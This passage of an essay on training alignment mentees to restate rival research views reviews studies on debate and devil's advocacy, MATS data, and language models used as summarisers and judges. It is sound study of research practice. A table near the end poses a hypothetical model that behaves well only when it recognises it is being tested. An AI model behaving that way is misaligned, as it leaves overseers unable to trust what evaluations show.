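The researchers didn't measure whether anyone understood the other side better. They checked whether the most convincing participants changed their minds the most, and found no sign of it. Immediately after the exercise, the students who had won on both counts had changed their views slightly less than the others. If the same is true in alignment, a mentor can't judge whether the exercise affected a mentee by whether the mentee passed.

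These results also weaken the other half of Caplan's inference, that a view is more credible if people who learn to explain it come to agree with it. The students moved towards a position the researchers had assigned. So if a mentee finds shard theory more plausible after three days of writing as a shard theorist, she should ask which argument persuaded her. If she can't name one, the writing may have caused the change. The students' shifts persisted, so waiting a month may not undo hers.

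The longest line of classroom research comes from David and Roger Johnson, educational psychologists at the University of Minnesota. In their method, structured academic controversy, a teacher divides four students into two pairs and assigns them opposite positions. Each pair prepares and presents its case, and the group argues. The pairs then swap sides and present each other's case. Finally, all four drop their positions and write a joint report. The Johnsons reviewed decades of studies and reported that students taught this way generally learned more and were better at taking other perspectives than students who debated, worked alone or discussed a topic while avoiding conflict.

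These results are encouraging, but the method includes reading, arguing, swapping sides and writing together, so they don't show how much the swap contributes. The students were also assigned sides, and the classmates who heard their restatements had been defending those positions for only a lesson or so. An alignment mentee has to restate a view she rejects to someone who has worked on it for years. The classroom results therefore support having mentees argue both sides of a question more directly than they support using approval from someone who holds the view as a test.

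Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a much smaller intervention in 1984. People who favoured or opposed the death penalty read studies pointing in both directions. Readers usually find more faults in a study whose conclusion they dislike. Asking them to be fair and unbiased didn't help much. It worked better to have them consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The researchers found a similar advantage in a second experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

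A mentee could use this question while reading for her statement. If she dismisses the maze experiment because the network was tiny, she can ask whether she would have made the same objection if the network had pursued a single clear goal. This corrects her judgement of the evidence, but she could still misunderstand what her rival believes.

Imagining the rival's point of view won't necessarily fix that. In 2018 Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on whether people predict someone's thoughts or feelings better when told to take that person's perspective. The tasks included spotting lies, telling real smiles from fake ones and guessing a spouse's preferences. The researchers found no consistent benefit, though most people expected one. Taking the other person's perspective made people's guesses less self-centred but no more accurate. In a final experiment, talking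 to the other person improved accuracy.

None of these tasks involved a technical argument, which a careful reader can partly reconstruct from the texts. But when an author leaves out a premise because it seems too obvious to mention, a mentee who only imagines the author's view will probably supply a premise of her own. Corrections from someone who holds the view give her information she didn't have, so they are likely to be the most useful part of the exercise.

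Spending more time with opponents may not help people pass. Brand and colleagues predicted that people who often read about a topic, or discussed it with those who disagreed, would pass more often. They found no benefit, and on vaccines people who discussed the topic more did slightly worse. Their measure was crude because it relied on people's own reports of how often they did this. Many of the conversations were also probably arguments in which nobody asked what the other person meant, which is very different from a holder marking a mentee's claims one by one.

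### What MATS measured

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has come close to measuring this in alignment. Its two-month research phase in summer 2023 had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, including Wentworth and Turner. At the beginning and end of the phase, the organisers asked scholars to rate from 1 to 10 how well they understood the major alignment organisations' research agendas. A 10 meant that they could talk to a researcher from any of those organisations and "pass their intellectual Turing Test", so that the researcher would consider them fluent in the organisation's agenda.

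On average, scholars rated themselves 1.75 points higher at the end. Two rated themselves a point lower. The organisers suggested that these two might have been inconsistent because they couldn't see their earlier answers, or might have realised they had understood less than they thought. One commenter on the organisers' report said they had focused so much on a few areas during MATS that their understanding of the wider field may really have declined. Another suggested that people forget agendas or miss changes to them. Someone replied that forgetting was plausible because scholars had first rated themselves just after a fast introductory course designed for breadth.

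The difference between these explanations matters for training. A scholar whose score falls because she has discovered her ignorance has made progress, while one who has forgotten the material hasn't. Nobody can distinguish the two cases from the rating alone, but a holder could do so by asking the scholar to state the same claim at the beginning and end of the programme.

The average increase is hard to interpret too, because nobody took the test. In Mastroianni's study, writers guessed the average success rate correctly but could not predict how well their own statements would do. If alignment scholars are similar, an individual's rating is very weak evidence of how they would do on the test, though the average may be more reliable. There was also no comparison group, and several things could have raised the ratings. Scholars could attend 23 seminars, though average attendance was low,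 and they worked alongside people with other mentors. The introductory course can't explain the rise after it ended, and around a quarter of scholars had attended none of its discussion groups. Some mentors had told scholars to give the course low priority.

No alignment programme appears to have published a direct test of restatement. MATS or a similar programme could run one without much extra work. It could randomly choose half its scholars to restate a rival claim and have someone who holds it correct their restatements, while the other half spent the same number of hours reading about the claim. Both groups would then predict how people who hold the claim would answer new questions, and someone who didn't know which group each scholar was in would score the predictions.

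A single cohort of 60 could miss a useful effect. With 30 scholars in each group, the programme would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a few hours of training. Three cohorts of that size would lower that minimum to about 0.4.

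## How the exercise becomes a polite summary, and how to prevent it

A programme that set this exercise every year would probably see it get easier. Mentees would pass accepted statements around, holders would skim the tenth draft, and everyone would settle into a tone that causes no trouble. They would end up with polite summaries. A polite summary is a restatement that nobody objects to, although its author couldn't use the view to answer a new question. This one, about prosaic alignment, is invented:

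> Prosaic researchers value empirical feedback. They think work on current models can teach us important lessons about future systems, though they recognise that not every result will carry over. They also care about methods that developers can use in practice.

A prosaic alignment researcher could mark every sentence of a polite summary "right", but nobody could work out from it which experiment he would run next or what result would make him give up his approach. Perhaps the quickest way to recognise such a summary is that most people in the mentee's own group, here agent foundations, could agree with every sentence too, because she has left out what the two groups disagree about.

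### Who approves the statement

The mentor is the most convenient judge but usually the wrong one. He has probably read the rival school's papers mainly to argue with them, so he will tend to approve a draft that describes the version of the view he rejects. The onlookers who praised Wentworth's account of Christiano before holders of the view objected to it were in a similar position. The mentor can check his own comments for signs of this. If he has written "they never really answer this" in the margin, he was judging the view rather than the mentee's statement of it. If he passed a first draft without corrections, he and the mentee may share the same picture of the view. Before a holder sees the draft, the mentor should write down which claims he expects the holder to mark wrong. If he misses most of them, he shouldn't be judging, and he may want to try the exercise himself.

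Holders know the view, but they can be too kind or too busy to correct a poor statement of it. The usual sign is a reply of "looks good" within a few minutes, or the same mark beside every claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a holder approves 95 per cent of accurate statements and, out of courtesy, 70 per cent of statements that miss the point. If the mentor initially thinks a statement is equally likely to be either kind, the holder's approval should raise the mentor's confidence that it is accurate from 50 to only about 58 per cent. If the holder approved only 20 per cent of the poor statements, approval would raise that confidence to about 83 per cent.

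Asking the holder which sentence he would change first helps because it makes criticism the polite answer. The mentor can also have the mentee insert one sentence she believes is false, tell the holder it is there, and ask him to find it. If he picks a different sentence, either she has made a second mistake or he wasn't reading closely, and a short conversation should settle which. A busy holder will check three claims in a scheduled half-hour more carefully than ten in an email.

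### Correct words and safe choices

A mentee can learn a school's vocabulary in a few weeks. She can write that reward strengthens context-dependent shards without knowing what a shard theorist would expect from a robot trained in two different kitchens. Two signs of this are that she answers different questions with the same sentences and that she can't explain the view without its special terms. The mentor can forbid the school's five most-used words for ten minutes and ask her to explain the view to someone from another field.

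The holder's marks may miss this problem, because a claim can be correct but hardly matter to the argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) dealt with a similar problem in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which rates 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, ethics, politics and other subjects. It scores how correct each critique is separately from how central its target is to the argument. Holders could also mark how central each claim in a restatement is. The polite summary above would score well on correctness and badly on centrality.

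Sometimes the exercise becomes a polite summary because the researcher chose a view that doesn't affect her own work. A theorist, for example, can fairly restate why prosaic researchers publish their code and learn nothing from it. To check a view before she starts, she can try to finish the sentence "If they're right, I should stop...". If she can't, she needs a different claim. If she is about to work for two years on a theory of ideal agents, a suitable claim would be "No theory of ideal agents will be ready before the first dangerous systems."

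Even a mentee who writes a good statement may never use it in her research. She posts it, people praise her fairness, and three months later it appears nowhere in her project notes. To prevent this, the mentor can set the exercise just before she chooses a project, then ask her for half a page that uses the accepted statement either as a reason to change her plan or as an objection to answer.

### Role-players and real dissenters

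Groups that worry about agreeing too easily often ask a member to play devil's advocate. Social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement and described two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, which she began in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The eight options ranged from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and everyone favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read arguments that supposedly came from the other three, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued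 for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

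*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then examined the solutions people proposed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In three others the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she believed it. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. The sincere dissenter led them to propose more solutions, and more creative ones, but none of the three devil's advocate conditions made a significant difference.

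In the closest comparison, the accomplice held the same belief and typed the same words in both conditions, and the group knew what she believed. The only difference was whether someone had asked her to argue. Nemeth's explanation, which she also gave in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade her to change her position. That fits the first two devil's advocates better than the third, who had a real opinion that the others could have tried to change. Perhaps people stop wondering what someone thinks once they hear that she was asked to argue.

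Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and found that real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams whose members each had information that the others lacked made better decisions with a devil's advocate than in free discussion, although they also had more emotional conflict. So a devil's advocate may help when useful facts are spread across a group, but still help less than someone who actually disagrees.

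These experiments all measured listeners, so they don't show whether a mentee learns anything by writing as a rival. Gamba and colleagues did measure the people arguing, and found that students moved towards the side they had to defend. Together, these results suggest that a mentee whose mentor assigns her to present shard theory to her own group might come to like it more, while her colleagues become surer that it is wrong. A mentor who wants to unsettle the group's views should invite a shard theorist, as Mill would have advised, and shouldn't introduce him as the official critic. The mentee's accepted statement is still useful before the visit, because it can clear up misreadings that would otherwise take up the visitor's time.

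*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, gives another reason why assigned dissent weakens. A devil's advocate has little to gain by pressing hard, so the procedure can turn into "a mere formality". A mentee is in the same position if she only needs approval from someone who holds the view, since the safest way to get it is to write something bland. The mentor can change this by giving her credit only for how well she answers new questions, not for her written statement.

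### When a language model writes the statement

An exchange in the comments under Rohin Shah's LessWrong shortform shows what can go wrong. A critic asked whether Google DeepMind had a roadmap for keeping superintelligent systems aligned, and Shah mentioned a paper of more than 100 pages that he had already linked. The critic posted a language model's summary of the paper and asked whether it was wrong. The critic said openly that Shah could point out mistakes and quote the relevant sections far more easily than the critic could read the paper from scratch, and that they didn't expect it to address the hardest problem.

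Shah replied that the summary was sometimes wrong, sometimes "correct but missing the point", and occasionally correct without being misleading. He didn't say which parts were which. He recommended the ten-page executive summary or the section on misalignment, but doubted that either would change the critic's mind, because he and his co-authors hadn't written for that audience.

It was reasonable to ask an author where to look, and Shah answered. It was less reasonable to ask him to correct the summary, because the critic hadn't written its sentences and might not believe them. Shah's corrections could have improved the text without revealing the critic's assumptions. The summary also didn't address a misunderstanding between the two. Shah thought the paper did contain a plan by the critic's latest standard, but that this standard had almost nothing to do with how people in AI safety normally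 use the word "plan". Someone who had read the ten pages could have asked him about that.

Mentees will be tempted to do the same thing, and a holder who suspects it will stop marking carefully. MATS has met the problem in its admissions. Its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 applicants to the summer 2026 cohort took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and that the possible results included "Cheated", for misuse of AI tools. A mentor can't easily check whether a mentee used a model at home, but he can ask her to write her first draft without one and then question her about it in person.

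After that draft, the mentee can ask a model for its own version, list every claim that appears in only one of the two, and check each against what holders have published. Some of the differences will come from the model's mistakes and some from gaps in her understanding. The holder can then spend time only on what she couldn't resolve.

### When a language model argues back

A model can also play the holder in a rehearsal. This takes none of the real holder's time, and the model can answer the same question twenty times, but its answers depend heavily on its instructions. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with politics, used prompts that told a model to hold a "strong and unwavering" ideology and never compromise. A model told to play a shard theorist this way would be a poor stand-in for Turner, who granted several of Soares's points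 and later revised one of his own arguments. The mentee should give the model the holder's texts, including his concessions and changes of mind, and ask it to cite a passage for each answer.

This can catch basic errors before the real session. It is much less likely to reveal a premise that holders never write down, because the model has only their writing to draw on. If the model concedes a point, that isn't evidence that a holder would. Nemeth's role-players were human, so her results don't carry over directly, but they give some reason to doubt that a mentee will be much unsettled by an opponent she set up herself. No published study appears to have tested whether alignment researchers accept a model's statement of their own school's view.

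### When a language model is the judge

Having a model mark restatements would save holders the most time, but it is also where a polite summary is most likely to pass. One example in the dataset shows how. An argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral assumption is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

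Three human raters gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. The objection uses the expected word and makes the expected kind of argument. A restatement can win approval in the same way.

Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better judges. When they compared how models and their main human rater ranked critiques of the same argument, the best model, GPT-5, had less than half the error of random scores (0.080 against 0.173). Letting a model reason for longer made little difference and sometimes made its judgments worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

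In August 2026, Anthropic published *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether newer models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 135 proposals. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored these from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with these preferences about 77 per cent of the time. The models got between about 41 and 60 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored above chance, and it did so narrowly.

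Models may still be able to state a safety researcher's view, because they can draw on what the school has published, often many times over. TASTE requires a preference between two new proposals, so no published post contains the answer, and a model has to apply priorities that researchers may never have spelled out. A mentee faces a similar difficulty when she moves from writing a statement to answering a question about a new case. The benchmark also covers only empirical proposals and records individual preferences, so it can't show how well a model would predict an agent foundations researcher.

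One of the models' weaknesses resembles the polite summary. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well it did so. Yet when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42 per cent of the models' explanations suggested that they had relied on how well each proposal answered it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A proposal can answer its question well and still be a poor use of four months. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent accuracy, so its overall score probably understates what it can do.

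One reader of the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't, and an author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side could form a considered opinion under those conditions. The models' scores are also uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way. The earlier *TastyBench* found models bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, but suggested that citations may be a flawed measure of research taste. For now, a mentor has little reason to let a model replace a holder, although models released since August 2026 may do better.

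The human results may be more useful to him than the models' scores. Before any discussion, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards they agreed 49 per cent of the time, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for revised scores that a researcher felt strongly confident about, where it reached 68 per cent. The equivalent figure before discussion was 59 per cent, and with only 65 comparisons afterwards, part of that increase may be luck.

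Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17 per cent of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 23 per cent to different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. Two holders could easily mark a restatement differently for the same reasons. After marking it separately, they should compare their marks, check for misreadings and revise. They should also say how sure they are of each mark, and the mentor should give little weight to marks they are unsure of.

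### Four questions that a polite summary can't answer

The mentor can ask these questions after the holder has accepted the statement. The answers below are invented, and no prosaic researcher has judged them. They concern the colleague from the opening example, who studies current models because he expects the first dangerous systems to come from similar training methods.

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
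|---|---|---|
| A model behaves well only when it can tell that researchers are testing it. Does this make his experiments worthless? | No. He'd say current models are still the best evidence we have, though we need to be careful. | He'd give up on experiments that only watch how it behaves in obvious tests. Then he'd study how it recognises a test, because he can train and inspect this model now. |
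| His method for getting models to admit mistakes stops working after further training. What does he do next? | He tries it on more models and bigger ones. | He varies the amount of further training to see whether the method fails gradually. If it does, he could hope for some warning on later systems. |
| What observation would trouble him most? | An AI causing a catastrophe. | Several methods that work on every model up to a certain size and then fail, with no sign of trouble in the smaller ones. |
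| What has changed in your own plan? | I appreciate empirical work much more, and I'll keep it in mind. | I'd planned six months of proofs about when agents keep their goals. I'll spend the first two weeks checking whether my definition of a goal fits anything in a small trained network. |

The weak answer to the first question isn't false, but the mentee could give it in response to almost any objection. In the better answer, she gives up part of the colleague's work and keeps the rest for a reason he would recognise. A mentor who doesn't know the view well can still check for the weak kind of answer by raising a second, quite different objection and seeing whether she gives the same answer.

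For the second question, the holder should write down his own answer before he hears hers. A published paper can take his place if she hasn't read it. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested models this way. The models saw a safety paper's main claim, with the other claims hidden, and proposed up to 64 experiments to go with it. Results depended more on the paper than on the model. Together, the models found all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of the seven in another. A mentor who wants to compare two mentees should therefore give them the same paper.

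A commenter on that work noted that authors can often justify several directions, which makes predictions hard to grade. The same is true of holders, and the low initial agreement among the TASTE researchers suggests that a single wrong prediction is weak evidence of misunderstanding. The mentor should ask the holder for cases where he feels strongly about what to do next, and accept a prediction that differs from the holder's choice if he says he would happily have run that experiment.

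The weak answer to the third question doesn't distinguish the colleague from his critics, because an AI catastrophe would trouble everyone in the field. A good answer describes an observation that would count against his view more than theirs. If the mentee's own school expects that observation, she and the colleague could look for it together.

The holder of the view can mark every answer except the last. The better answer to that question commits the mentee to investigating something, and the mentor can ask her two weeks later what she found.

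### A mentee who changes nothing

A mentee may take the exercise entirely seriously and keep her plan exactly as it was. If the mentor insists on a change, he will get one, probably a small experiment that nobody needs and that she drops at the first deadline. And if her plan was a good one, most exercises ought to leave it alone. She can show that she engaged with the view through the first three questions, none of which requires her to agree with it. Her answer to the fourth might then be:

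> Nothing has changed. His case depends on weaker systems failing first, in ways people can study and fix. I work on failures that I expect to appear only when it's too late to fix them. He agrees that his experiments wouldn't cover those, but he thinks they're unlikely and I don't. I'd drop my project if someone found the failure I study in a system that people could still correct.

In the longer answer, she names the premise she rejects and a result that would change her mind. "I learned a lot, but I still think theory is essential" expresses the same decision but gives the mentor nothing to check. The mentor should write the date on the longer answer and return to it when someone publishes a relevant experiment.

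One such answer is very weak evidence about whether the exercise is working, but a long run of them is stronger evidence. If a well-chosen exercise has a 20 per cent chance of changing a mentee's plan, ten independent exercises would all change nothing about 11 per cent of the time, and twenty about 1 per cent of the time. A mentor who has set twenty without seeing a plan change should suspect that he has been choosing views that don't challenge his mentees' plans, or setting the exercise after they have already made up their minds.
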